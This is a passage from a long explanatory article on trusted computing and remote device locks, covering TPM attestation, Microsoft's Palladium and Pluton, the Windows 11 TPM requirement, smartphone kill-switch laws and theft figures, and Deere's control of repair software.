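The server receives 888 instead of the expected 536. The operating system's core is the same on both machines, but the final value depends on everything before it.

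The altered loader cannot erase its own fingerprint, because the firmware recorded it before the loader ran. Under the toy rule, it could still restore the register to 536 by reporting 915 instead of 267 for the operating system's core. Real TPMs prevent this with hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen result.

A TPM can also protect a key by releasing it only if the registers hold the right values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, can work this way, so a thief who starts a stolen laptop from another operating system does not get the key. The same check can lock out the owner. Microsoft advises people to turn BitLocker off, or save a recovery key, before they switch a PC from one TPM to another.

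Attestation identifies software but does not show whether it is safe. To judge that, the server needs a current list of good values, which change with every firmware update. Keeping this list current is easiest for an employer, which knows what its own PCs should be running. Microsoft describes companies that allow access to their documents only from PCs that a management service has found to be healthy, using the TPM's log as evidence because malicious software cannot easily fake it.

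### Proving that a TPM is genuine without naming it

A signature is useful only if the server knows that a real TPM made it. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key and a certificate for it. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, Camenisch (2007) writes that a TPM could in principle use this key to vouch for the separate keys it signs reports with. But then every website would see the same endorsement key, and two shops could use it to match their customer records, as they could with the Pentium III's serial number.

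One way round this is for a go-between to check the endorsement key and certify a fresh key without mentioning the endorsement key in the certificate. The go-between would still know which fresh key belonged to which machine, and could tell the shops. Another way is to put the same secret key in every TPM. Camenisch (2004) points out that nobody could then tell the TPMs apart. But a thief who extracted the key from one TPM could imitate them all, and cancelling that key would cut off every honest owner.

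In 2004 cryptographers at IBM, HP and Intel published a better answer called direct anonymous attestation, and the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, adopted it. The TPM generates a secret number. An issuer, such as the TPM's maker, checks the endorsement key once and signs the number without seeing it. The TPM can then prove to any server that it holds a number with a valid signature, without revealing the number or the signature. Even if the issuer and the server share their records, they cannot tell which TPM produced the proof.

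The scheme can also give each site its own pseudonym for the machine. For example, the TPM's secret number might be 6, while the bookshop's name converts to 2 and the pharmacy's to 3. The TPM raises each site's number to the power of 6, divides the result by 23 and sends the site the remainder.

- Bookshop: 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18.
- Pharmacy: 3⁶ = 729, which leaves 16.

The bookshop sees 18 every time, so it can recognise a returning customer, but it cannot match 18 to the pharmacy's 16. With numbers hundreds of digits long, working back to the secret is impractical. If somebody extracts a TPM's secret and publishes it, each site can calculate the matching pseudonym and refuse it.

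A machine can also use a new random number in place of the site's name, so that even a single site cannot link two visits. Chen stresses in *Direct Anonymous Attestation* that users can choose whether a particular site may link their signatures, but a site could turn away anyone who chooses not to be linked.

Intel had earlier patented a way to scramble a serial number separately for each website, which produced the same kind of pseudonym as direct anonymous attestation. Direct anonymous attestation also proves that the reply comes from genuine hardware, which the Pentium III could not do.

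In 2017, *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, reported severe shortcomings in the TPM 2.0 commands for anonymous attestation. The published security proofs were incorrect, and a caller could make the TPM perform calculations with its secret key that weakened the key's protection. The paper proposed a fix.

Even a perfect version would hide only which machine was replying. The server would still identify the software running on the machine and could refuse service because of it, which was the main fear in the dispute over Palladium.

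### Palladium and the fear of remote control

Two projects that critics often discussed together caused the first dispute. EFF's *Trusted Computing* (2003) distinguishes between them. One was Palladium, a Microsoft operating system project later renamed the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. The other was the hardware specification of an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which later became the Trusted Computing Group. Intel had mentioned the alliance when it gave up the Pentium III serial number.

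The security engineer Ross Anderson thought the serial number had been a first step towards the same goal. In *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson (2003) wrote that Intel had planned since the mid-1990s to put such functions inside its processors, and that the bad public reaction seemed to have made it pause and "seek safety in numbers". This is Anderson's interpretation of Intel's motives, but it fits the order of events.

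In Anderson's example, Disney's server would send a film only after a PC proved that it was running an approved player and that no other program could read the player's memory. The film would come with a key that the chip would release only to that player. Disney could set any conditions, such as charging a dollar for each viewing or banning playback in certain countries. The PC's owner could not avoid these conditions by altering the player, because the chip would then withhold the key.

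Anderson worried more about documents than about films. A law firm that had received protected files from a thousand clients over five years would need permission from each of them to move from Microsoft Office to a rival program, so Microsoft could raise its prices without losing the firm. Courts might order software companies to delete a defamatory paper from every machine that held it, and a dictator's police could do the same to a dissident's writing. Anderson also imagined a US president with a button that turned off all the PCs in China, which he called only a slight exaggeration.

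Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing". He warned in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that a reporter might be unable to open a leaked memo, and that some versions of the plan would stop people from installing free operating systems at all. US legislators considered a bill requiring all computers to support such technology, but it failed.

Microsoft presented Palladium as protection against viruses, among other things. Stallman answered that existing programs would keep running under Palladium, so viruses would too. Anderson agreed, because viruses mostly exploited the scripting functions of approved programs.

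The strongest reply to the critics came from IBM, a member of the consortium. *TCPA rebuttal* accused Anderson of wrongly treating the chip, Palladium and copy protection as the same thing. It compared the chip to encryption, which can protect good or bad applications, and argued that opposing copy protection was no reason to reject a chip that also guarded a person's own keys and files. The distinction was fair, because much of what Anderson feared depended on Palladium and on software companies' later choices. But it did not answer the objection that attestation gives outsiders a new way to set conditions on what an owner runs.

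EFF accepted most of the proposed security functions and objected mainly to attestation. As a compromise, it suggested an "owner override", which would let an owner at the keyboard make the computer send a false report about its software. A remote attacker could not use the override, so attestation would still warn owners about tampering. But attestation would no longer help websites enforce rules against owners, so film companies had no reason to want the override. The TPM standard did not include it.

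People could turn the chip off, as Anderson acknowledged, but they would then lose access to files and services that needed its keys. He predicted that by 2008 the drawbacks of turning it off might be "simply intolerable". The civil liberties groups that fought the Pentium III's serial number had made a similar argument about websites that might come to require the number.

### What Microsoft dropped, and what happened on phones

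Anderson's worst predictions about PCs had not come true by 2008. In 2005 Microsoft said the next version of Windows would include only the part of the plan that protected start-up and the disk, which became BitLocker. The rest would have required developers to rewrite programs for a separate protected environment, and Microsoft said customers had not wanted that. The protests made Palladium notorious, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed to its failure, because the work of rewriting software is enough to explain it.

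The consortium had softened its design as well. According to Anderson, the first version of the chip supervised the start-up process, while the second only recorded it. Anonymous attestation was another concession, since it addressed the complaint about a fixed identifier.

By 2015 Stallman considered the TPM harmless, because it had been "a total failure" at enforcing copy protection. In 2022 he reversed this judgement and wrote that TPM 2.0 did support attestation and that the threat had become real. But the example in his essay comes from phones, where Google's Play Integrity service checks whether a device is running an official version of Android. Some banking apps therefore refuse to run on GrapheneOS, a modified version.

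This is good evidence that companies will use attestation to exclude people who change their operating system, but weaker evidence against the TPM, because the Android check does not need one. Phones also suit this kind of check better than PCs, because their makers supply hardware and software together, which leaves fewer combinations for an outsider to recognise.

### Pluton, a TPM inside the processor

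Anderson had also predicted that the chip would eventually be built into the main processor, where tampering would be harder. Microsoft announced such a design, Pluton, in November 2020. It had already used the technology in its Xbox consoles and in Azure Sphere, its platform for small connected devices.

A separate TPM communicates with the main processor over wires on the circuit board, and an attacker who has the machine can try to read the signals. AMD, Intel and Qualcomm build Pluton into the same chip as the main processor, so it has no such wires. Microsoft (2022) argued that this makes a lost or stolen laptop much harder to attack physically.

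| Form of TPM | Where it runs | Who usually delivers firmware updates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chip | Its own chip on the circuit board | The PC's maker |
| Firmware TPM | Intel's or AMD's management processor | The PC's maker |
| Pluton | A security processor inside the main chip | Microsoft, through Windows Update, as well as the PC's maker |

Microsoft also writes Pluton's firmware. When the PC starts, Pluton loads a copy from the flash chip on the circuit board, and Windows then replaces it with a newer version if it has one. This lets Microsoft send fixes to owners without waiting for PC makers. The German chip maker Infineon could not do this when a flaw caused its TPMs to produce weak keys. Owners had to wait for their PC maker to release the fix, and some makers might never do so for old machines.

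On some Intel chips, Pluton differs less from a firmware TPM than its name suggests. According to heise's *Microsoft security controller Pluton is also coming to Intel Core*, the data sheet for Intel's Core Ultra 100 describes a security engine that provides Pluton's essential functions and runs on the same hardware as the Management Engine, but with different firmware.

### Lenovo, Dell and a developer's tests

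Lenovo announced the first PCs with Pluton in January 2022, but decided to ship them with the feature turned off. *Lenovo Will Not Enable Microsoft’s Pluton Processor by Default* quotes the company's list of seven AMD ThinkPad models, whose owners could turn Pluton on themselves. Dell kept Pluton out of most of its business PCs, saying it did not fit "Dell's approach to hardware security", according to Windows Central's *Why Dell and Lenovo aren't using Microsoft Pluton for security*. In May 2022, however, Acer released the first laptops with Pluton on by default.

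Free software users worried that Pluton would stop PCs from running Linux, but neither Lenovo nor Dell gave that as a reason. Dealers gave a commercial explanation in the trade magazine CRN's *Microsoft Pluton Is Getting Hammered By Intel vPro*, saying that PC makers preferred Intel's vPro, which they had offered for years. Dell also sold its own security functions.

Matthew Garrett, a developer with long experience of Linux and secure boot, thought the fears "understandable but misplaced". Writing as mjg59 (2022), Garrett explained that a Pluton acting as a TPM does nothing until the firmware or the operating system instructs it to. It cannot stop the main processor from running a program, and it cannot detect what the processor is running unless something sends it that information. Microsoft could block unapproved programs through a Windows update if it wanted to.

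Garrett applied the same reasoning to updates. Microsoft could write Pluton firmware that handed over the owner's disk encryption key, but Windows already has that key. He argued that people who do not trust Microsoft should avoid Windows, and that Microsoft would then have no way to force an update on Pluton.

*Quick update on Pluton and Linux* (mjg59, 2022) reports that Pluton was off by default on a ThinkPad Z13 that Garrett tested in December 2022. It was not obviously visible to the operating system, so it seemed to be fully disabled. When Garrett turned it on, two devices appeared. One was a TPM, which worked under Linux after Garrett wrote a patch. Garrett could find no program that used the other device, which was not a TPM but also seemed to respond only to commands.

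These tests showed that Pluton did not lock out other operating systems, as people had feared it would, at least on that laptop with its firmware at the time. They did not show what the second device is for. In his first article, Garrett also asked whether Pluton could read main memory directly or help decide which firmware may run, and he wanted Microsoft to explain. Owners cannot answer these questions by installing their own firmware, because Pluton runs only what Microsoft has authorised.

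Garrett was less worried than Stallman about attestation on PCs. PCs vary so much that a website with a strict list of approved values would turn away many legitimate visitors, and a determined user could pass the website's request to another machine running the approved software. Garrett wrote in January 2022 that nobody had bothered to block people this way, although most PCs had a TPM. The argument depends on PCs staying varied, because a usable list becomes easier to write as more of them share one security processor with one company's firmware.

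Microsoft's *New Windows 11 features strengthen security to address evolving cyberthreat landscape* (2024) announced that Pluton would be on by default in every Copilot+ PC, its new category of PCs for running AI. Microsoft now lists Pluton in several generations of processors from AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. There is no known organised campaign against Pluton on the scale of the Palladium protests.

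### The Windows 11 requirement

In June 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would require TPM 2.0, for upgrades as well as new PCs. *Hardware root of trust*, part of Microsoft's security guide, gives two reasons: version 2.0 supports stronger cryptography than its predecessor, and future security functions can rely on the TPM if every PC has one.

Windows 11's TPM requirement has a sound argument behind it. Software makers seldom build on a component that only some customers have. Microsoft had for years required a TPM in new PCs that it certified, but it could not assume that an older PC had one that was turned on.

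Microsoft's published evidence was weaker. In 2021 it said that a combination of Windows Hello sign-in, disk encryption, secure boot and two methods of isolating sensitive code had reduced malware by 60%. That figure supports turning on all of these features together, but it does not show how much the TPM contributed, and secure boot and the isolation methods can work without one. It also does not show that retiring a PC is safer than running Windows 10 on it with current updates, which was the choice that mattered to owners of older machines.

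The TPM was only one of several requirements. Windows 11 also needs a recent processor, which for Intel mostly means the eighth generation, introduced in 2017, or later. A PC from 2016 might have a TPM 2.0 and still fail the compatibility check. Some owners had a TPM that was turned off, and could pass the check by turning it on in the boot firmware.

Estimates of how many PCs cannot upgrade to Windows 11 therefore count those that fail any of its requirements. In December 2023 the research firm Canalys estimated that 240 million PCs, about a fifth of those in use, could become electronic waste. The US consumer group PIRG warned that up to 400 million could not upgrade. The number without a TPM is probably much smaller.

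### Objections to the chip and objections to the waste

Those who objected to the TPM itself were mostly free software supporters who had opposed Palladium. They wanted Microsoft to leave the TPM out or give owners full control of it, so longer support for Windows 10 would not have satisfied them.

A much larger group objected to replacing machines that still worked. PIRG organised a petition asking Microsoft to extend support for Windows 10, and consumer and repair groups made similar demands. Their complaint would have been the same if Windows 11 had required more memory instead of a security chip. In August 2025 a Californian, Lawrence Klein, sued Microsoft, alleging that it was ending support in order to sell new PCs built for its AI products. Klein wanted free updates to continue until few people still used Windows 10. Microsoft ended normal support on 14 October 2025, as scheduled.

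By then Microsoft had already begun to make concessions on updates. It had long sold extra years of security updates to businesses, and for Windows 10 it offered consumers one extra year as well. People could pay $30, redeem Microsoft loyalty points, or get the updates free by backing up their settings to Microsoft's online storage. Windows Central's *Windows 10 End of Life* described the offer as free, but with some extra steps.

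Euroconsumers, a group of European consumer organisations, objected to the conditions. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to drop the backup condition in the European Economic Area, although people there still had to sign in with a Microsoft account. Owners elsewhere did not get the same terms, even though the software was identical. The most likely reason is that European consumer groups could appeal to the region's competition and digital market laws.

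The second extension came with much less publicity. On 25 June 2026 Microsoft moved the end of consumer updates from October 2026 to 12 October 2027. *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* (Bissett, 2026) found that the company did this by adding an editor's note to an old blog post and editing a web page. *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* (James, 2026) noted that a memory shortage was raising PC prices at the time. Higher prices made it harder to tell people to buy a new PC, so they may have influenced the extension more than the petitions did.

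The updates reach only people who enrol. In September 2026 Microsoft released 966 fixes in one day, its largest monthly batch ever, including two for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Bissett pointed out that Windows 10 PCs outside the programme received none of them. Microsoft had justified the Windows 11 requirement on security grounds, but it made these PCs less safe.

### Who has moved to Windows 11

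Five years after its release, Windows 11 ran on more than 70% of Windows PCs, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026). Its share had fallen in July 2026 to 68.93%, almost a percentage point lower than in June, according to figures from the analytics firm StatCounter reported in IT之家's *2026 年 7 月全球桌面 Windows 份额* (2026). The fall came just after Microsoft extended the updates, but one month's change in a web survey is too small to show that people had stopped upgrading because of the extension.

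PC gamers had moved to Windows 11 at about the same rate. *Windows 11 surpasses 70% among PC gamers on Steam* (Hales, 2026) used the June user survey from Steam, the largest online shop for PC games.

Estimates of the share of PCs still on Windows 10 differ widely. StatCounter's figures imply about 30% in the summer of 2026, while *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reported 16.9% in July. StatCounter measures visits to websites, so the two probably cover different groups of machines. Given the usual estimate of more than a billion Windows PCs, even the lower share would be roughly 170 million machines or more.

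These figures are weak evidence of whether people approve of the TPM. Every new Windows PC has one, so anyone who replaces an old machine gets a TPM without separately choosing it. Hale's *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11* (October 2026) attributes the latest moves mainly to the rising cost of staying on Windows 10. Businesses pay for each extra year of updates, and Microsoft doubles the price every year.

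## Smartphone kill-switch laws

No law required Microsoft to make the TPM a condition of running Windows 11, but phone makers came under more direct pressure. In 2014, Minnesota and California passed laws requiring anti-theft functions in new smartphones. California's law covered a function that both critics and supporters called a kill switch. Civil liberties groups warned that police could use it against protesters. Most of the industry agreed to provide anti-theft functions before the laws took effect. By 2026, London's police were asking phone makers for stronger locks.

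### Locking a phone to an account

Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. It works in four steps.

1. The owner signs in to an Apple account and turns on Find My iPhone. Apple's server records that this phone belongs to that account.
2. After a theft, the owner signs in from another device and marks the phone as lost. The phone locks when it next connects to the internet.
3. The thief erases the phone to get rid of the lock. An erased iPhone has to contact Apple's server before anyone can use it.
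4. The server recognises the phone and refuses to activate it until somebody enters the owner's user name and password.

The refusal in step 4 does not depend on step 2, so it protects owners who have not yet noticed the theft. An owner who gets the phone back can sign in and use it as before. The phone industry described this and rival designs in its *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*, which Minnesota required it to submit by January 2015.

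The lock needs a hardware identifier because the server has to recognise a phone that has lost all its data. Microsoft told Minnesota that it used a unique identifier in each Windows phone to link the phone to an account and send it commands. Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, had the hardware check each command so that an attacker who had broken into the operating system could not lock a phone maliciously or unlock a stolen one.

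Mobile networks can also share a list of stolen phones' IMEI numbers and refuse to connect those phones. US carriers completed a database of stolen 4G phones in November 2013. But a blocked phone still works over Wi-Fi and on any network that does not use the list. About 75% of phones stolen in London quickly go to countries where British blocking has no effect, according to police analysis reported in Mobile News' *EE teams up with filmmakers to spotlight organised phone theft*.

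Activation Lock still works abroad because an iPhone contacts Apple wherever it is. That makes it a better deterrent than blocking by a single network, which can only refuse its own service, but it also gives one company the technical means to disable its phones worldwide.

### How prosecutors moved the industry

In June 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, held a summit on phone theft and launched Secure Our Smartphones, a coalition of prosecutors, police and other officials. San Francisco police estimated that half of all thefts in the city involved a mobile device, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NYC, San Francisco aim to stop 'Apple picking' phone muggings*. London's mayor joined in August, as the press release *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative* (2013) announced.

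Industry officials had argued that a permanent kill switch was dangerous because hackers might trigger it. By April 2014, however, legislators had introduced bills in California, New York, Illinois, Minnesota and both houses of Congress, and the two prosecutors had given manufacturers until June to find a solution.

On 15 April 2014 the wireless industry's trade group, CTIA, announced the *Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment*, signed by Apple, Samsung, the main US carriers and others. They promised that new phone models made after July 2015 would have a free tool that could erase the owner's data remotely, lock the phone and, as far as was technically feasible, prevent its reactivation. The owner could reverse the lock. But the tool could be offered as a download, so phones could be sold without it installed.

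The prosecutors described the wireless industry's anti-theft commitment as a welcome step that fell short, because owners would have to find the tool and turn it on. Gascón called the approach "a losing strategy" (Collins, 2014, *Wireless industry makes anti-theft commitment*). A thief usually cannot tell whether a phone has a lock, so the deterrent depends on most phones having one.

The California bill, SB 962, stalled in the state Senate in late April. *California smartphone 'kill switch' bill advances* (Thompson, 2014) reported that it passed by 26 votes to 8 on 8 May, after amendments that the bill's author, Mark Leno, said had removed Apple's and Microsoft's opposition. In June, Google and Microsoft said they would put a kill switch in the next versions of their phone operating systems. These systems and Apple's ran 97% of US smartphones, according to CBS News' *Crime data show iPhone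 "kill switch" curbs thefts*. Poulos (2014) reported that the big companies had dropped their opposition by August, although CTIA was still campaigning against the bill.

Gascón's office suggested that CTIA was protecting phone insurers' profits. The director of the Consumer Federation of California said carriers took in several billion dollars a year from theft insurance. This gave carriers a motive, but it does not show that CTIA took its position because of insurance. The warning about hackers was reasonable in itself.

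Political pressure explains other companies' actions better than Apple's. Apple unveiled Activation Lock in the same week that the prosecutors launched their coalition, so it must have started work on the feature earlier. The other companies made their promises after the bills appeared, and the technology analyst Jeff Kagan doubted they would have done so without pressure from lawmakers and the public.

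### What Minnesota and California required

Minnesota's governor signed the first of the two laws on 14 May 2014, and California's governor signed the second in August. Both applied to phones made on or after 1 July 2015, but California's law required much more.

| | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|
| Required function | "Antitheft functionality", undefined | Disables calls, texts, web browsing and apps for an unauthorised user |
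| On the phone at sale? | Preloaded or downloadable, free | Yes |
| Default | Not specified | Prompt to turn it on during set-up |
| Owner's right to refuse | Not specified | At any time |
| Reversible by the owner | Not specified | Yes |
| Survives a factory reset | Not specified | Yes |
| Use by the authorities | Not specified | Subject to the state's rules on shutting down communications |
| Penalty for selling a phone without it | Not specified | $500 to $2,500 per phone |

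An earlier Minnesota bill would have required a "kill switch" that made a lost or stolen phone inoperable. Carriers that did not comply would have had to give customers free theft insurance, according to a summary by Eleff, a Minnesota House analyst. The final act, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740*, dropped both provisions and closely matched CTIA's voluntary commitment.

Minnesota was stricter about the market for stolen phones. Dealers in used phones had to record each seller's identity and keep the record for three years, film the seller's face, and pay by cheque or electronic transfer. They could not buy from anyone under 18.

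*California Business and Professions Code Section 22761* (2017) requires a function that can "render the essential features of the smartphone inoperable to an unauthorized user". The function does not have to block calls to 911, emergency alerts or calls to an emergency number the owner has chosen, because the law does not count these as essential features. Only the owner, or someone the owner selects, may turn the function off.

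California's law requires the phone to "prompt an authorized user to enable" the function, so a maker can comply by asking the user during set-up whether to turn it on, although the default is often described as opt-out and the law itself uses that word. The prompt avoids the problem prosecutors had seen in the voluntary commitment, that owners had to find the tool themselves, and still leaves the decision to the owner. Nvidia later cited this kind of user control when it rejected the comparison between phone locks and a kill switch in AI chips.

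Manufacturers indicated that most phones sold in the United States would meet California's kill-switch standard because they did not want to make a separate model for the state, according to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015).

### Could the police switch off a protest?

In August 2011, managers of BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, cut mobile phone service in four stations shortly before a planned protest against the police. California responded with section 7908 of its Public Utilities Code, which restricted such shutdowns. In 2014, opponents of SB 962 feared that it would let the authorities disable the phones themselves.

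In a letter to the state Assembly about SB 962, EFF (2014) agreed that anti-theft tools were useful but called the required function a "backdoor". The bill did not say who could activate it, and EFF thought it would be hard to build a switch that only the owner could use. Section 7908 already gave officials a legal procedure for interrupting service, and the bill would add the technical means to every phone. Owners could opt out, but EFF expected few to change the default.

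The Center for Democracy and Technology made the case more urgently that August, while police in Ferguson, Missouri, were confronting protesters and ordering people to stop recording. It warned in Common Dreams (2014) that police could use a kill switch to stop protesters from coordinating and to shut down video recordings of police misconduct. It particularly objected to an exception in section 7908 that let officials act in an emergency without a judge's prior approval.

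SB 962 addressed these objections by making any government request to use the function subject to section 7908. That section, which the California Legislature had written for network shutdowns, normally required officials to get a court order first. The judge had to find probable cause that someone was using the service unlawfully, that serious and immediate danger would result without a shutdown, and that the shutdown was narrow enough to protect lawful speech.

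The emergency exception was also narrower than the article suggested. It applied only when there was immediate danger of death or great bodily injury and too little time to get a court order. Officials then had to apply to a court within six hours, or within 24 if the emergency made that impossible, and the shutdown had to meet the same tests as one made under a court order. A judge could therefore review the decision, but possibly not until the protest was over.

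The final law still does not say who can trigger the lock, describing only a function that works "once initiated and successfully communicated to the smartphone". It lets only the owner turn the function off, but its only protection against unauthorized use is the legal procedure in Section 7908, which would not stop a hacker. That section covered state and local bodies, and its definition did not mention federal agencies.

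The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) has since moved those legal limits, repealing section 7908, which was due to expire in 2020, and putting similar rules in the Penal Code. A shutdown now also has to leave people with ample other ways to communicate, and anyone affected can ask a court to restore service. But the kill-switch law still refers to the repealed section, as the copy in LegalFina's *Section § 22760* shows. A court would probably apply the new rules, since they replaced the old ones.

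EFF also objected that a legal requirement would stop the technology from developing. It counted more than 30 anti-theft products besides Apple's and feared that the tools phone makers chose would crowd them out. The law partly addresses this objection by accepting hardware, software or both and letting companies offer additional tools. However, it makes the manufacturer or operating system provider supply the required function, which gives independent apps a smaller role.

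### Did the locks reduce theft?

Most of the early evidence came from officials who had campaigned for the locks. They compared police figures from before and after Apple introduced Activation Lock.

| City | Period | iPhones | Other phones, or all phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | January to May 2014, against the same months of 2013 | Robberies down 19%, thefts from a person down 29% | Samsung robberies and thefts from a person up more than 40% |
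| New York | January 2013 to December 2014 | Thefts down 25% | All phone robberies down 16% |
| San Francisco | Before and after Activation Lock | Robberies down 38% | |
| San Francisco | January 2013 to December 2014 | Thefts down 40% | All phone robberies down 27% |
| London | Before and after Activation Lock | Thefts down 24% | Monthly average for all phones halved after September 2013 |

MacTrast reported the first set of iPhone figures in June 2014, citing the New York Times. AppleInsider's *Police say iOS 7 Activation Lock is significantly reducing thefts* gives the Samsung figure, and SC Magazine's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch* gives the longer comparisons.

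Samsung phones serve as a rough comparison group. Samsung had put a similar lock on only a few recent models by the spring of 2014, and owners had to turn it on. Extra police patrols or a general fall in street crime should have reduced thefts of both brands. Instead, iPhone thefts fell while Samsung thefts rose, which is good evidence that thieves responded to the iPhone's lock.

It is weaker evidence that the lock reduced theft overall, because some thieves may have switched to stealing other brands. Suppose a city has 100 iPhone thefts and 50 Samsung thefts a year. If iPhone thefts fall by 25% and Samsung thefts rise by 40%, the total falls by only 3%, from 150 to 145. With 10 Samsung thefts at the start, the same percentages would reduce the total by 19%, from 110 to 89. Samsung thefts may also have risen partly because Samsung sold more phones.

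Total phone robberies fell in both American cities over the two years, which suggests that switching did not cancel the whole benefit. But these totals have no comparison group, so better policing, a general fall in robbery or changes in how people reported thefts could explain part of the decline.

Surveys can include thefts that victims never reported to the police. The magazine Consumer Reports estimated that 1.6 million Americans had a smartphone stolen in 2012, and in June 2015 it reported that thefts were declining. Such national estimates show the scale of the problem but cannot separate the effect of locks from other causes.

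The Minnesota and California laws cannot have caused any of these early declines, since neither applied to phones made before July 2015. The declines are evidence about a feature that Apple introduced voluntarily. The laws extended such features to other brands and made it harder for companies to drop them later.

### London asks for stronger locks

Activation Lock did not end phone theft. London recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, more than a decade after Apple introduced the feature. Thieves had found software that could reset a stolen iPhone despite the lock, according to GMX. They also wrapped phones in foil to block the signals that would let owners track or lock them, and dealers broke some phones up for parts.

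The Metropolitan Police spent two and a half years pressing manufacturers to do more. In June 2026 the force announced an agreement with Apple in *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*. Apple now shares data on whether stolen phones reconnect to a network and has changed its security worldwide. Samsung and Google were also making changes.

Apple turned on Stolen Device Protection by default, a change that IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) loosely described as a kill switch that was now on by default. The setting delays changes to passwords and other security settings when the phone is away from familiar places, which gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost before a thief who knows the passcode can take over the account. GMX reported that Apple had also fixed the weakness that let thieves reset phones.

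IBTimes UK reported that reactivations of stolen phones had fallen by around 60% and credited the data-sharing deal. The security changes are a more likely cause, because sharing data helps police trace a phone but does not stop anyone activating it. Until a few months before the announcement, security flaws had let thieves reactivate most stolen phones, according to police comments in Vibe 107.6's *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves*. The new figure is promising but early, because it came from a recent sample, according to Police Professional's *Phone theft falls as Met secures agreement with Apple* (2026). Thieves may have been holding some of those phones until they found another way to reactivate them.

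Phone thefts in London were already falling before Apple's 2026 changes. They fell by 12% in 2025, to 71,867, and by a further 19% in January to August 2026, to 39,793, compared with the same months of 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026). The police had been using drones, fast electric bikes and facial recognition against thieves, and they arrested more than 700 people in September 2026 alone. No published comparison separates the effect of this campaign from that of the locks.

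Early police data indicate that thieves have adapted again, increasingly posing as a trusted organisation or threatening victims to get the password that unlocks the phone. The police also worry that thieves will turn to Android phones, as New York's thieves seem to have turned to Samsungs in 2014.

For that reason the Metropolitan Police wanted ministers to compel every manufacturer to follow Apple. In October 2026 it was still asking the government to consider a law so that companies would maintain and improve their protections over the long term. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, promised further work with phone companies but did not announce legislation.

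## Remote disabling by manufacturers and the right to repair

Under California's phone law, only the owner can turn off an anti-theft lock. Makers of tractors, printers and other machines have often kept that power for themselves, as many owners have discovered while attempting a repair. Since 2016 courts and regulators have made several companies loosen such locks, but most of these companies still use them. In 2026 Deere & Company, the largest US maker of farm machinery, agreed to offer farmers the repair software it had reserved for its dealers.

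### How makers lock parts and machines

Parts pairing ties a component to one machine. A chip in the component stores a serial number, which the machine's firmware checks against a list. Suppose a repairer replaces a phone's original screen, number 4471, with number 9052 from an identical phone. The new screen is genuine and undamaged, but because its number is not on the list, the firmware may show a warning, turn off a feature or reject the screen. If only the maker's software can add new numbers to the list, swapping screens between two identical phones can leave both faulty.

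Remote disabling requires a control unit with a mobile connection. In a typical design it works in four steps.

1. The maker's server sends a command addressed to one machine's serial number.
2. The machine's control unit receives the command over the mobile network and checks that it is genuine.
3. The unit passes the command over the machine's internal wiring to the engine's controller.
4. The controller keeps the engine from starting until it receives a command to unlock.

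A machine with no signal cannot receive a remote disabling command, so a thief who disconnects the antenna in time may avoid the lock. Parts pairing works without a signal because the firmware already contains the rule.

### A repair that stops at the last step

A large Deere tractor or combine harvester can contain more than 20 electronic control units, small computers that each run part of the machine. The *Amended Complaint* (2025), which the Federal Trade Commission and five states filed against Deere, describes what happened when one needed replacing.

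1. The display shows a fault code. The farmer usually cannot tell from it whether the repair requires a dealer. Of 2,958 codes that only a dealer could resolve, 185, or 6%, came with a message to contact one.
2. The farmer pays $3,160 for a year's use of Customer Service ADVISOR, the version of Deere's repair software that it offered to the public. It gives less diagnostic information than the dealers' version.
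3. The farmer finds the faulty unit, buys a replacement and installs it.
4. The new unit needs a software file from Deere's server. The public version cannot install the file, so the farmer has to stop here.
5. A dealer's technician connects the full version, installs the file, calibrates the unit and clears the code.

The technician could not read or alter the code in the file, so the farmer lacked Deere's permission to install it rather than any programming skill the technician had. Dealers generally charged $130 to $200 an hour, including travel time to the farm. An hour's work with an hour's drive each way would cost $390 to $600 in labour, even though the farmer had already fitted the part.

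The complaint notes that people sometimes call this parts pairing, although the new unit lacks software rather than failing a serial number check. A control unit cannot work without the right program, and the dispute was over who could install it.

### Why Deere kept the software for dealers

Deere earns a large share of its profits from spare parts. Its dealers almost always used Deere parts, while farmers and independent shops more often bought cheaper ones. The FTC quoted one executive as saying, "If we get the machine in the shop we can control the parts," a strategy Deere summed up in the slogan "Control the Wrench".

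Deere released its limited repair tool for farm machinery in 2017. An employee predicted that nearly all customers would find it too expensive, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available". In 2023 Deere promised the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation, timely access to repair tools on fair terms. The same year, Colorado passed a law requiring makers of farm machinery to supply such tools. The FTC alleged that neither the promise nor the law led Deere to change anything.

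Deere called the lawsuit baseless and denied that the way it distributed its tools was anticompetitive. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that Deere also argued it could not monopolise repairs because it did not directly provide them. In earlier debates over state laws, the company had warned that open access could endanger operators, expose its intellectual property and let people defeat pollution controls.

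An owner who can change an engine's software could turn off its exhaust treatment, so the warning about pollution sounds reasonable. But the dealers' tool only installed files that Deere had written, and sharing it would not by itself let a farmer rewrite them. The FTC called Deere's arguments a pretext and quoted a dealer who called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". The agency chose these quotations from Deere's files to support its case, and no trial has tested them.

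### Two settlements with Deere

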